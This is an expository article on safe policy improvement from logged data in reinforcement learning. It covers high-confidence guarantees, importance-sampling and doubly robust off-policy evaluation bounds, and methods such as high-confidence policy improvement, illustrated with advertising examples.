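# Learning policies from logged data with performance guarantees

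## What does it mean to guarantee a policy before it is deployed?

Many organisations record their decisions and what followed. An online retailer logs which advertisement it showed each visitor and whether the visitor clicked, and a hospital logs treatments and recoveries. Safe policy improvement is the problem of using such records to find a better decision rule, with evidence before anyone deploys it that it will not do worse than the old one. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn decision rules from experience.

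Suppose the retailer's current rule picks advertisements by the visitor's region and the last product viewed. An analytics team fits a new rule to a year of logs and reports that it would raise clicks by 60%. The manager who has to approve the change has good reason to hesitate, because nobody has ever run the new rule, the estimate comes from logs that the old rule produced, and the company could lose money if the estimate is wrong. Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, then at Adobe Research, wrote in a talk abstract in UC Irvine's *Winter 2017* (2017) seminar list that many techniques find a good strategy from a batch of data, but few results guarantee how it will perform in the real system. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, add that managers do not usually allow an untested strategy to go live without some guarantee of its performance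 relative to the current one.

### The decision problem

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has these parts:

- a set S of states, where a state is what the company knows when it decides (the visitor's region, pages seen, advertisements already shown);
- a set A of actions, here the advertisements it could show;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that the visitor's next state is s′ after action a in state s;
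- a reward at each step, say 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, with mean r(s, a);
- a distribution p₀ over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In advertising, this assumption holds only if the state includes enough of the visitor's history.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. Running it on one visitor produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the return is the discounted sum of those rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a visitor who clicks on the second and fifth visits has a return of 0.9 + 0.9⁴, or about 1.56. Another visitor under the same policy might never click and have a return of 0. The policy's performance, ρ(π), is its expected return, the average over all the trajectories it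 could produce. The return includes later visits because an irritating advertisement may get a click today but cause the visitor to stay away for the next three visits.

The batch is the set of logged trajectories, and the learner cannot add to it. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the batch. The baseline policy, π_B, is the one now in use, which a new policy must match or beat. The two policies are often the same, and Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) use the terms interchangeably in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. But a company may hold logs from several earlier policies, and sometimes nobody wrote the old policy down. In *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Simão (2023) lists dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management as fields where people supervised the data collection and the behaviour policy remains unknown.

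### The guarantee

The basic promise has this form:

P( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_B) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here π is the policy that the learning method returns, ζ is the shortfall below the baseline that the organisation will tolerate, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. If the baseline earns 0.50 discounted clicks per visitor, with ζ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, then the method must have at least a 95% probability of returning a policy worth 0.49 or more. A safe policy is one that comes with this guarantee. The details vary between authors. For example, Petrik and colleagues set the tolerated shortfall to zero and use ζ for the gain over the baseline that their method can guarantee.

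The probability refers to the draw of the data. Each policy's performance, including the baseline's, is a fixed number, even if nobody knows it exactly. The batch of logs varies, because a different year of visitors would have left different logs, and the same method would then have returned a different policy. If 1,000 companies were identical except for the luck of their logs, then with δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 would end up with a policy that falls short by more than ζ, and none of those companies could tell from its logs that this had happened. The failure probability applies to each run separately, so a company that reran the method on fresh logs every month for five years should expect three bad policies in 60 runs if each run failed at the full 5% rate.

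The baseline always satisfies the condition, so a method could meet any δ, however small, by always returning the baseline. The guarantee is therefore of little use unless we also know how often the method finds an improvement and how much data it needs to do so.

The guarantee concerns average return, so a policy can meet it by doing better overall while doing much worse for some people. It also doesn't cover the outcome for any one individual, who experiences a single trajectory and a single return, as noted in slides from a 2019 talk at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS). This limitation matters a great deal for a patient but hardly at all for advertisements.

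The guarantee also does not concern physical safety. Chow, in *Safety in Sequential Decision Making*, distinguishes safety relative to a baseline from safety relative to constraints in the environment, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a system from overheating. The second kind is usually modeled as a constrained MDP. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that this model restricts the optimal policy through signals that may be unrelated to the reward. A delivery robot could beat its baseline on average return and still hit more pedestrians if the reward did not account for pedestrians. Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, lists five uses of the word "safe", including a self-driving car that provably never crashes if some model holds and a stock-market agent with a bounded value at risk. His example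 of "monotonic safety", an advertising policy that always improves with high probability, is closest to the formula above.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A company considering a new policy faces two kinds of uncertainty. The first, epistemic uncertainty, comes from not knowing the environment exactly. For example, the company can only estimate how often visitors click on a given advertisement, though more data reduce this uncertainty. The second, aleatory uncertainty, comes from randomness in the environment itself, so it remains however much data the company logs. Even if the company knew every click rate exactly, it could not know whether the next visitor would click.

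More data makes the estimated click rate of an advertisement more precise, but it doesn't reduce the variation between individual visitors. If the true click rate is 2%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.14 percentage points after 10,000 showings and 0.014 percentage points after a million. The standard deviation of a single visitor's outcome is 0.14 clicks in both cases.

*Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023) illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a farmer who must choose pesticides. The weather is aleatory. The pests' response to each pesticide is epistemic, and it is hard to learn because one trial takes a year and a failed crop can be catastrophic. Petrik also plots the season's profit under three policies, each with an expected profit of $1,000 but with very differently shaped distributions. A farmer with a loan to repay would care which distribution she got, but ρ(π) is the same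 for all three.

The guarantee averages over aleatory uncertainty because ρ(π) is an expectation. It accounts for epistemic uncertainty through δ, which covers the chance that the learner has drawn wrong conclusions about the environment from an unlucky batch of data. A method that controls one kind of uncertainty may not control the other.

### Why the best-looking policy carries no promise

Ordinary batch learning does not aim for this guarantee. In its simplest form, described in lecture notes from the University of Washington, it evaluates every candidate policy on the data and picks the one with the highest estimate. For a full MDP, Nadjahi and colleagues describe the basic objective as solving the most likely model, which means estimating the transition probabilities from the logs and then computing the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. Petrik and colleagues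 show that this policy's distance from the true optimum is bounded by an amount that grows with the model's largest error in any state and action, but that nothing guarantees the policy will match the baseline.

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value can make performance worse. Suppose a company's current advertisement has a click rate of 5%, known almost exactly from 100,000 showings. The logs also hold 20 other advertisements with 100 showings each, all with a true rate of 4%. Each has about a 21% chance of getting six or more clicks and so looking better than the current one, and the chance that at least one does is 99%. The highest count among the 20 averages about eight clicks, so the learner typically estimates a rate of about 8%, a 60% improvement on the baseline. If the company switches, its click rate instead falls to 4%, a fifth below the baseline.

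Each of the 20 estimates is unbiased, but keeping the largest introduces bias because it is more likely than the others to have been inflated by chance. More data would help; with 10,000 showings each, the highest of the 20 estimates would average about 4.4%, and the learner would keep the baseline. But the number of candidate policies grows much faster than the amount of data. With ten kinds of visitor and 20 advertisements, there are 20¹⁰ policies that assign one advertisement to each kind, or about ten trillion. In a sequential problem, errors also carry over between states, because the estimated value of each state is used to estimate the value of every state that leads to it.

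The obvious remedy is pessimism, which scores each candidate by a lower bound on its performance. In the example, a bound that allows for 20 comparisons at δ = 0.05 gives an advertisement with eight clicks in 100 a score of about 2.3%. This is well below the baseline's 5%, so the company keeps the baseline. However, pessimism can also reject real improvements. An advertisement would need at least 13 clicks in 100 for its lower bound to exceed 5%, and one with a true rate of 7%, two-fifths better than the baseline, would get that many only about 2% of the time.

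Caution need not lower the average result, though, because choosing actions with overestimated values also hurts average performance. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) trained policies that fall back on the baseline wherever uncertainty is high. On randomly generated MDPs, these policies beat those from existing algorithms in both mean performance and safety.

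### Four approaches

The four-part division below is adapted from Ghavamzadeh's talks. In an abstract for a talk at UC San Diego, he describes three approaches to safety relative to a baseline (off-policy evaluation, robust control and conservative exploration) and also mentions risk-sensitive policies. His web page likewise lists a talk called *Three Approaches to Safety in Sequential Decision-making*. Risk sensitivity is counted here as the fourth approach, though its guarantee, unlike those of the other three, is not defined relative to a baseline.

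Off-policy evaluation estimates ρ(π) without running π, using the batch and the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. It multiplies each logged return by an importance weight, which is the probability of the logged actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. The analyst computes a lower bound on ρ(π) from these weighted returns, and the company deploys the new policy only if the bound exceeds the baseline's performance. This provides a guarantee before deployment without a model of how visitors behave. Petrik and colleagues object that existing methods of this sort either adopt the new policy everywhere or keep the baseline everywhere, even when the data would support a change in only some states.

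Robust control needs a simulator, which the company can build from its logs, and a bound on how wrong that simulator may be in each state. Together they define an uncertainty set, which contains all the models compatible with the data. The method looks for a policy that does at least as well as the baseline in every model in the set. If the real environment is one of them, the policy is safe, and again the company knows this before deployment. The guarantee therefore depends on the error bound. If the bound is too optimistic, the guarantee no longer holds, and the company sees no sign of the problem.

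Both approaches are limited to what the old policy tried. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that offline methods often require a baseline that explores a good deal, which few commercial rules do. One remedy is to alternate, learning offline, running the improved policy for a while and then learning again from the new logs. Conservative exploration goes further and lets the algorithm learn while it acts in the real system, given a baseline policy and permission to experiment. It guarantees that, at every point during learning, the total reward so far is at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned. If the baseline brings in 1,000 clicks a day and α = 0.05, the algorithm must have at least 9,500 clicks after ten days. Because the guarantee covers the total, the algorithm may have a poor ninth day if the first eight went well.

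Risk-sensitive methods change the objective. *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) describes the aim as minimising some measure of risk as well as maximising the usual criterion. A method might subtract λ times the variance of the return from its mean, or maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean return over the worst fraction q of outcomes (many authors, including Petrik, write α for q). These methods need a model of the environment or a way to sample returns from it, and their guarantee concerns the spread of those returns. A policy chosen this way can therefore have steady returns but a lower average return than the policy it replaced.

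Petrik and Ghavamzadeh point out that most of the older work on these objectives assumes the model is known. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still counts the unknown model as a major challenge and proposes learning algorithms that don't need one. A company that wants steadier revenue and has only its logs must therefore deal with both kinds of uncertainty, because it must estimate the lower tail of the returns from data in which bad outcomes may be rare.

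## How can logged data show how well an untried policy would perform?

The retailer can estimate how a new policy would perform by multiplying each logged return by its importance weight, a method called importance sampling. This gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the old one did, and less to those it would produce less often.

Suppose the old policy shows each visitor advertisement A or B with equal probability, and that 6% of visitors click on A and 2% on B. The new policy would show A 90% of the time. Each logged showing of A gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each showing of B a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Each advertisement appears in half the logged visits, so the weighted average click rate is ½ × 1.8 × 6% + ½ × 0.2 × 2% = 5.6%. This equals 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 2%, the click rate the new policy would get.

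### The importance-weighted return

The same idea works for whole trajectories. Write μ for the behaviour policy. The probability that a policy π produces a trajectory τ is a product of the starting probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities:

Pr(τ | π) = p₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Dividing this by the same expression for μ cancels the starting and transition probabilities, because the visitors are the same whichever policy is running. Only the action probabilities remain, so the importance weight is

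w(τ) = Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | μ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

This cancellation is why the analyst needs no model of how visitors behave. The importance-weighted return is w(τ)R(τ), where R(τ) is the return of the logged trajectory. Averaged over the trajectories that μ produces, it is

E[w(τ)R(τ)] = Σ Pr(τ | μ) · [Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | μ)] · R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | π) · R(τ) = ρ(π)

Each logged trajectory therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance, and so does the mean over n of them.

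The sum runs only over trajectories that μ can produce, so the last step requires coverage, meaning that μ must give some probability to every action π might take. If the new policy would show a third advertisement that the old policy never showed, the trajectories containing it are missing from the sum, and the estimate in effect counts their return as zero. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) prove that the estimate is then not too high on average as long as no return is negative, which they ensure by rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1. A lower bound on performance therefore stays valid without coverage, but it undervalues policies that take actions the old policy never took.

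The derivation doesn't require the recorded state to be Markov either. Thomas and colleagues note that their results also apply to problems where the policy observes only part of the state, provided that its choices depend only on those observations. If the old policy's choices also depended on something missing from the logs, such as a salesperson's impression of the customer, the weights are wrong.

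### How the weights grow

Now suppose that each visitor comes 20 times. On every visit, the old policy chooses A or B with probability 0.5 each, while the new one chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The weight is now a product of 20 factors, 1.8 for each A and 0.2 for each B. A typical logged trajectory has ten of each and a weight of about 0.00004. A visitor who saw A all 20 times has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000.

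The old policy produces an all-A trajectory for about one visitor in a million, while the new one would produce it for 12% of visitors. A log of 100,000 visitors has only a 9% chance of containing such a trajectory. If the log does contain one and its return is 1, that single visitor adds 1.27 to the estimated average return, even though the true average lies between 0 and 1. The estimate is unbiased only because rare large overestimates balance frequent underestimates.

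If every return were exactly 1, the weighted returns would have a standard deviation of about 141, and the mean of 100,000 of them would have a standard error of about 0.45. Each extra visit multiplies the average squared weight by 1.64, so the variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) calls this the "curse of horizon".

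A guarantee needs a lower bound as well as an estimate. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent values X₁, …, Xₙ that lie between 0 and b. With probability at least 1 − δ, their true mean is at least

(1/n) Σ Xᵢ − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

In the example, b is about 127,000. With 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the bound subtracts about 490 from an estimate of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Reducing the subtracted amount to 0.1 would take 2.4 trillion trajectories.

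### Truncating the weighted returns

Thomas and colleagues made such bounds usable by capping each weighted return Xᵢ at a threshold c, which gives Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). Capping can only lower the mean, so any valid lower bound on the mean of the Yᵢ is also a valid lower bound on ρ(π). The range used in the bound is now c instead of b.

To the truncated values they apply an empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance observed in the sample and divides the range by n, where Hoeffding's divides it by √n. With a single threshold for all trajectories, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

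ρ(π) ≥ Ȳ − s √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

where Ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the truncated values. The full theorem allows a different threshold for each trajectory, so a company can pool logs from several old policies.

A low threshold c discards much of the mean, while a high one increases the two deductions. In the 20-visit example, suppose again that every return is 1, so that the new policy's true performance is 1. With c = 800 and 95,000 trajectories, truncation lowers the mean to about 0.48, the variance term subtracts another 0.11 and the range term 0.07, which leaves a bound of about 0.30. This is still far below 1, but the company could at least compare it with its baseline.

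The theorem requires the analyst to fix the threshold c without looking at the data used to compute the bound. Otherwise she could try many thresholds and keep whichever gave the highest bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore use 1/20 of the trajectories to predict which c will give the highest bound, and compute the bound itself on the other 19/20. They chose that split based on preliminary experiments and call the scheme ad hoc.

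They compared four bounds on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The batch held 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps from a suboptimal policy, and they evaluated a modified version of that policy. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest in the batch was about 316, and the sample mean was 0.191.

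| Bound | Range it depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | the threshold c | 0.154 |
| Anderson | the largest value observed | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | the largest value possible, divided by n | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | the largest value possible, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |

The two negative bounds are uninformative because returns cannot be below 0. Anderson's inequality, which uses the sample's whole distribution, gives a usable bound, but it requires all trajectories to come from a single behaviour policy. The best threshold was about 100, where the range term lowers the bound by less than 0.01.

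This is one batch from a small simulated problem, and the amount of data needed varies greatly between problems. In a marketing simulation where visitors rarely clicked, the same method needed two million trajectories to establish an improvement of about an eighth.

### Tighter bounds that hold only approximately

The truncated bound is valid for any distribution of returns, which makes it conservative. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares it with two standard statistical methods that give tighter bounds.

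The first is Student's t-test, which treats the mean of the weighted returns as normally distributed and sets the bound at X̄ − t s/√n, where t is the appropriate percentile of Student's distribution. The central limit theorem justifies this when n is large, but if the weights are very skewed, n may have to be larger than the company can ever reach. The second is the bootstrap. The analyst draws n weighted returns from the batch with replacement, records their mean, repeats this 2,000 times and uses the value that 5% of the means fall below as the bound. A refinement, bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrapping, adjusts for skew. The bootstrap assumes that the batch resembles the distribution that produced it, and if the batch has no all-A visitor, the resamples won't have one either.

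Thomas and colleagues tested how often each method errs by drawing samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and computing 95% lower bounds on its mean in 100,000 trials. A valid bound should exceed the true mean in at most 5% of trials. The truncated bound never exceeded it, which shows how conservative that method is. The t-test's error rate was well under 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while BCa's stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. Thomas (2015) reran the experiment with a million trials in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* and found that BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%.

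This was an easy test, though, because the gamma distribution rarely produces extreme values. It has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 71, and only about one draw in 23 million is ten times the mean or more. In the mountain-car batch, the largest weighted return was more than 1,600 times the mean. We can therefore learn little about long trajectories from the 5% error rates.

When the weights are that skewed, the estimate is usually too low, because the batch probably lacks the largest values. A low estimate is harmless for a lower bound only if zero is the worst possible return. When returns are negative, as costs are, a batch full of near-zero weights pulls the estimate up towards zero. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, saw this in preliminary experiments, where bootstrapping without rescaled returns gave overconfident bounds.

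Thomas and colleagues call such methods "semi-safe", meaning they would be safe if they didn't rely on a false but reasonable assumption. They add that if visitors' behaviour drifts over time, the error from assuming a normal distribution may be minor compared with the error from assuming that the future resembles the logs.

### Reducing the dependence on the horizon

All of these bounds still start from a product of 20 ratios, or 200 if the trajectory has 200 steps. Later estimators shorten, offset or avoid this product, but most of them need a new assumption to do so.

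**Per-decision importance sampling** weights each reward by only the ratios up to its own step, because later actions cannot affect it. A click on the third visit does not depend on the advertisement shown on the tenth. The estimate from one trajectory is Σₜ γᵗ wₜ rₜ, where wₜ is the product of the ratios from step 0 to step t. In the example, the largest weight is 1.8 on the first visit, 357 on the tenth and still 127,000 on the twentieth. The estimate remains unbiased and requires only that the log record each reward separately. The method does not help when the whole reward comes at the end, as with a patient's survival.

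**Weighted importance sampling** divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The estimate is a weighted average of observed returns, so it can't fall outside their range. But it is biased. If the batch holds a single trajectory, its weight divided by itself is 1, so the estimate is the return the old policy earned. As Hanna and colleagues explain, the estimate moves from the old policy's performance towards the new one's as data accumulate, so the analyst has to assume the batch is large enough for the remaining bias to be small.

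If the new policy is worse than the behaviour policy, this bias makes its estimated performance too high. Hanna and colleagues consider that harmless when the only question is whether the new policy beats the behaviour policy, because the bound should still fall below the behaviour policy's performance. But the bias can matter when a company's current baseline is worse than the policy that produced its logs. A new policy could then be worse than the baseline and still appear better, because its estimate relies on returns that the earlier, better policy earned.

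**Doubly robust estimators** add predictions from a model. Let q̂(s, a) be the predicted return after action a in state s if the new policy chooses all later actions, and let v̂(s) be the average of q̂ over the new policy's actions in s. For a single step the estimate is

v̂(s) + w · ( r − q̂(s, a) )

In the one-visit example, suppose the model predicts click rates of 5.5% for A and 2.5% for B. The first term is 0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 2.5% = 5.2%. The correction averages ½ × 1.8 × 0.5% − ½ × 0.2 × 0.5% = 0.4%, which brings the total to the correct 5.6%. The weights now multiply the model's errors instead of the rewards, so good predictions leave little for them to inflate. The estimate comes out right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right, hence the name. Over a whole trajectory it becomes

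Σₜ γᵗ [ wₜ ( rₜ − q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ) + wₜ₋₁ v̂(sₜ) ], with w₋₁ = 1

A confidence interval requires more than a correct average. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) gives the usual condition, which is that the estimated weights and the predictions must both converge faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the number of logged transitions. At exactly that rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data. Because N^(−1/4) is slower than the N^(−1/2) rate of classical statistics, flexible machine-learning models may satisfy the condition, but an analyst with one batch of data cannot easily check whether hers do.

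**State-distribution ratios** replace the product over time with a comparison of how often the two policies visit each state. Let d_π(s) be the discounted share of time that π spends in state s. Then

(1 − γ) ρ(π) = E[ ( d_π(s) / d_μ(s) ) · ( π(a | s) / μ(a | s) ) · r(s, a) ]

with the average taken over states and actions as μ visits them. Each reward now carries one state ratio and one action ratio, however long the trajectory. If the advertisements had no effect on the state in which visitors return, the state ratio in the 20-visit example would be 1 everywhere and no weight would exceed 1.8.

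The difficulty is that nobody has observed d_π, because nobody has run π. The DICE family of methods (short for "distribution correction estimation") infers the ratio from a balance condition. The new policy's visits to a state must equal the visits that start there plus the discounted flow from other states:

d_π(s′) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ d_π(s) π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

Writing d_π as the unknown ratio times d_μ gives an equation that the analyst can estimate from logged transitions and solve for the ratio.

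This time the state must be Markov, because the balance condition treats all visits to a state as equivalent, regardless of what came before. The old policy must also visit every state with positive probability. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier confidence intervals of this kind assumed either that the logged transitions were independent draws or that the influence of the starting state fades quickly, and batches with a few short trajectories generally satisfy neither assumption. For problems with finitely many states and actions, their interval avoids both assumptions by taking the worst case over a set of distributions close to the logged one.

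**Model-based bootstrapping** uses simulation instead of weights. Hanna and colleagues resample the logged trajectories, fit a transition model to each resample, simulate the new policy in every model and take the fifth percentile of the results as a lower bound. They tested this, along with bootstrapped importance sampling and a bootstrapped doubly robust estimator, on a 100-step mountain car task and on CliffWorld, where the agent steers around cliffs to reach a goal. The two methods that used models needed less data to reach tight lower bounds than those that used importance sampling alone. Their error rates were close to or below the allowed 5%, except with extremely little data, such as two trajectories.

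Model-based bounds also assume that the chosen family of models contains the true one. When Hanna and colleagues fitted polynomial models to CliffWorld, whose dynamics are linear, the model-based bound settled well below the true performance, and more data did not correct it. A bound that is too low is safe, but they warn that a wrong model can also produce one that is too high, and their theoretical limit on the bias is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice. The wrong model also worsened the doubly robust bound, which was looser than the bound from weighted per-decision importance sampling until the batch became larger.

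Sometimes a model is the only option. Analysts cannot compute importance sampling weights directly without knowing the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. A deterministic new policy is also a problem for importance sampling, because a trajectory's weight drops to zero as soon as a logged action differs from the one the new policy would take. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each step, only about one 20-step trajectory in a million would match the new policy throughout.

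### How much coverage is enough?

The derivation required only that μ give some probability to each action that π might take. The all-A visitors meet that condition and still ruin the estimate, so in practice the estimate's quality depends on how much of the new policy's behaviour the batch contains, which varies between candidate policies. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating a policy requires coverage only of the trajectories that policy would follow, so it can succeed on a batch that covers too little to find the best policy. The retailer's logs might give a precise estimate for a rule that changes the advertisement in two regions but almost no information about one that changes it everywhere.

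When there are only a few states, the analyst can check coverage by counting. Larger problems describe each state by numerical features, and a state can then count as covered even if no visitor was ever in it, as long as its features are a combination of ones in the data. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* that the right definition of coverage remained unclear even for linear models, the simplest such case, and that earlier candidates had undesirable properties. They propose "feature-dynamics coverage", which measures coverage in the system that describes how the features change from one step to the next. It reduces to several earlier definitions under the extra assumptions those required.

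### Confidence intervals in 2025 and 2026

Shi sorts existing confidence intervals by the estimator they start from and by the technique used to build the interval (concentration inequalities, normal approximation, bootstrapping or empirical likelihood). Nearly all of them assume that the new policy was fixed in advance. If the policy was chosen using the same batch of data, its interval must be computed from held-out data.

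*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measures statistical coverage, the share of runs in which the interval contains the policy's true value. The paper proposes two methods that supplement the logs with trajectories from a generative model. DR-PPI estimates average performance from the simulated trajectories and corrects that estimate with importance-weighted real ones. CP-Gen estimates the policy's value from one particular starting state. The intended coverage was 95%.

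| Problem | DR-PPI | CP-Gen | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control (simulated) | 96% | 98% | 50 |
| Sepsis treatment (simulated) | 96% | 92% | 50 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 96% | 92% | 25 |
| Potassium dosing (hospital records) | 98% | 94% | 50 |

These figures are encouraging but come from few runs. In a 50-run test, a method with a true coverage of 95% would score 92% or less about a quarter of the time, and one with a true coverage of 88% would score 92% or more about as often.

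Many of the intervals were also too wide to be useful. In inventory control, the DR-PPI interval was about 1,918 wide around a true value of −429, compared with 1,930 for ordinary importance sampling. On the hospital records, the DR-PPI interval was 1.19 wide around a value of 0.746, slightly wider than the interval from bootstrapped importance sampling. Other methods sometimes did far worse. Treating the simulated trajectories as real gave an interval only 0.008 wide on the hospital records, but it missed the true value. A doubly robust estimator with a poor model gave an interval more than 10³¹ wide on HalfCheetah. Mandyam and colleagues recommend using the narrower of the DR-PPI and bootstrapped importance sampling intervals, and leave a rigorous rule for choosing between them to future work.

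The proof for DR-PPI holds only in the limit of infinite data. Mandyam and colleagues sometimes cap the largest weights, and their theory does not account for the resulting bias. Truncation in the 2015 bound could only make that bound more cautious, but bias in either direction can make a two-sided interval miss the true value.

They also tested the effect of small errors in the old policy's assumed probabilities. In the inventory problem, the old policy chose uniformly among 11 actions, so each had a probability of about 0.091. Raising the assumed probability by 0.01 for five actions and lowering it by 0.01 for another five cut coverage from 96% to 90% for DR-PPI and from 98% to 84% for CP-Gen. A shift of 0.02 cut DR-PPI's coverage to 82%. An error of 0.01 is 11% of the true probability, and repeating it in the same direction for 20 steps would change the weight by a factor of about eight.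 Companies avoid this problem if they log each action's probability at the time instead of having to reconstruct it later.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) constructs an interval for the return of a single future trajectory under the new policy, rather than for the policy's average return. The interval has a probability guarantee, though approximation errors can weaken it. Because individual returns vary by chance (aleatory uncertainty), the interval stays wide however large the batch becomes. It is better suited to telling one patient what to expect than to deciding whether a policy beats the baseline on average.

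## How can a new policy be found and certified with the same batch of data?

The bounds in the previous section apply to a policy the analyst fixed before looking at the data. Usually she has only one batch of data and must use it both to find the policy and to test it.

Someone who tests one bad policy at δ = 0.05 will accept it by mistake at most 5% of the time. If they test two bad policies on the same batch and deploy whichever passes, a mistake about either one is enough, so the error rate can reach 10%. This is the multiple comparisons problem. With 20 bad policies, the error rate could reach 64% if the tests were independent, and a computer search may go through thousands of policies. In preliminary experiments, Thomas searched for the policy with the highest lower bound and accepted it if that bound exceeded the baseline. The error rates were well above δ. He compares this method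 to forming a hypothesis from data and then testing it on the same data.

The analyst can search for a policy using one part of the batch and test a single candidate on the rest. Alternatively, she can use a wider bound that holds for every policy in the search at once.

### One candidate, one test

High-confidence policy improvement, the method of Thomas and colleagues, holds data back. It has four steps:

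1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search for a single candidate policy using only the training set.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋, the performance that the user requires. Otherwise return "no solution found", and the company keeps its current policy.

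The test set is not used to choose the candidate, so the guarantee holds however the search works. A bad search only makes the company miss improvements. But the guarantee is relative to ρ₋, which in the experiments was an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If that estimate is too low, a policy slightly worse than the initial one can pass.

The test set may not be able to certify the policy with the highest predicted performance, so Thomas and colleagues also predict the result of the test during the search. They use the mean and spread of the weighted returns in the training set to calculate what the lower bound would be with as many trajectories as the test set holds. If the predicted bound is at least ρ₋, the candidate's score is its predicted performance. Otherwise, its score is the predicted bound. Suppose ρ₋ is 0.50, and one policy has a predicted performance of 0.60 and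 a predicted bound of 0.42, while another has 0.55 and 0.51. The first scores 0.42 and the second 0.55, so the search ranks the second higher.

With few trajectories, the search tends to overfit. It finds a policy that looks excellent on the training set and seems certain to pass, and which then fails. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one:

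(1 − κ) π_B(a | s) + κ π(a | s)

With κ = 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes with probability 0.4 must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 under the candidate policy. A small κ keeps the candidate close to the initial policy but rules out large improvements. κ is chosen by cross-validation, in which the training set is split into up to 20 parts, the search runs on all but one, and the resulting policy is scored on the part left out.

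Mixing also keeps the importance weights small. In the 20-visit example, where the old policy chose A or B with equal probability, the largest weight for a policy that always shows A is 2²⁰, or about a million. Mixing that policy with the old one at κ = 0.2 produces a policy that shows A 60% of the time and reduces the largest weight to about 38.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on mountain car, with 100 trials for each setting. With 50 trajectories, the exact bound never led to a change of policy. With 900 it produced safe improvements, and they report that cross-validation reduced this to 400, though they don't show those results. With 5,000 trajectories, the method found an optimal policy with the exact bound, the t-test and the bootstrap. In a small grid world, Thomas found that cross-validation greatly improved the results with the exact bound but slightly worsened those with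 the bootstrap at 700 trajectories, probably because overfitting was no longer a problem and the restriction only excluded good policies.

At δ = 0.05, the guarantee means that the method returns a bad policy at most 5% of the time. Thomas warns that this does not make a policy that passes the test good with 95% confidence. An algorithm that returns "no solution found" 95% of the time and a terrible policy the other 5% satisfies the guarantee, yet every policy it returns is bad. If 1,000 companies used a method with this guarantee and only 60 of them received a new policy, 50 of those 60 could be bad. Thomas later dropped the name "high-confidence policy improvement" because the method is not guaranteed to improve the policy, or even change it. An older algorithm, conservative policy iteration, is guaranteed to improve any policy that is far enough from optimal, but in his grid world it needed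 more data to make one change than his own methods needed to get close to the optimum.

### Repeating the test

Daedalus repeats the method so that a company can keep looking for improvements after deploying the first. It runs the accepted policy with the highest predicted performance, adds a fifth of the new trajectories to the training set and the rest to the test set, and then searches and tests again. It discards the test set each time it adopts a new policy.

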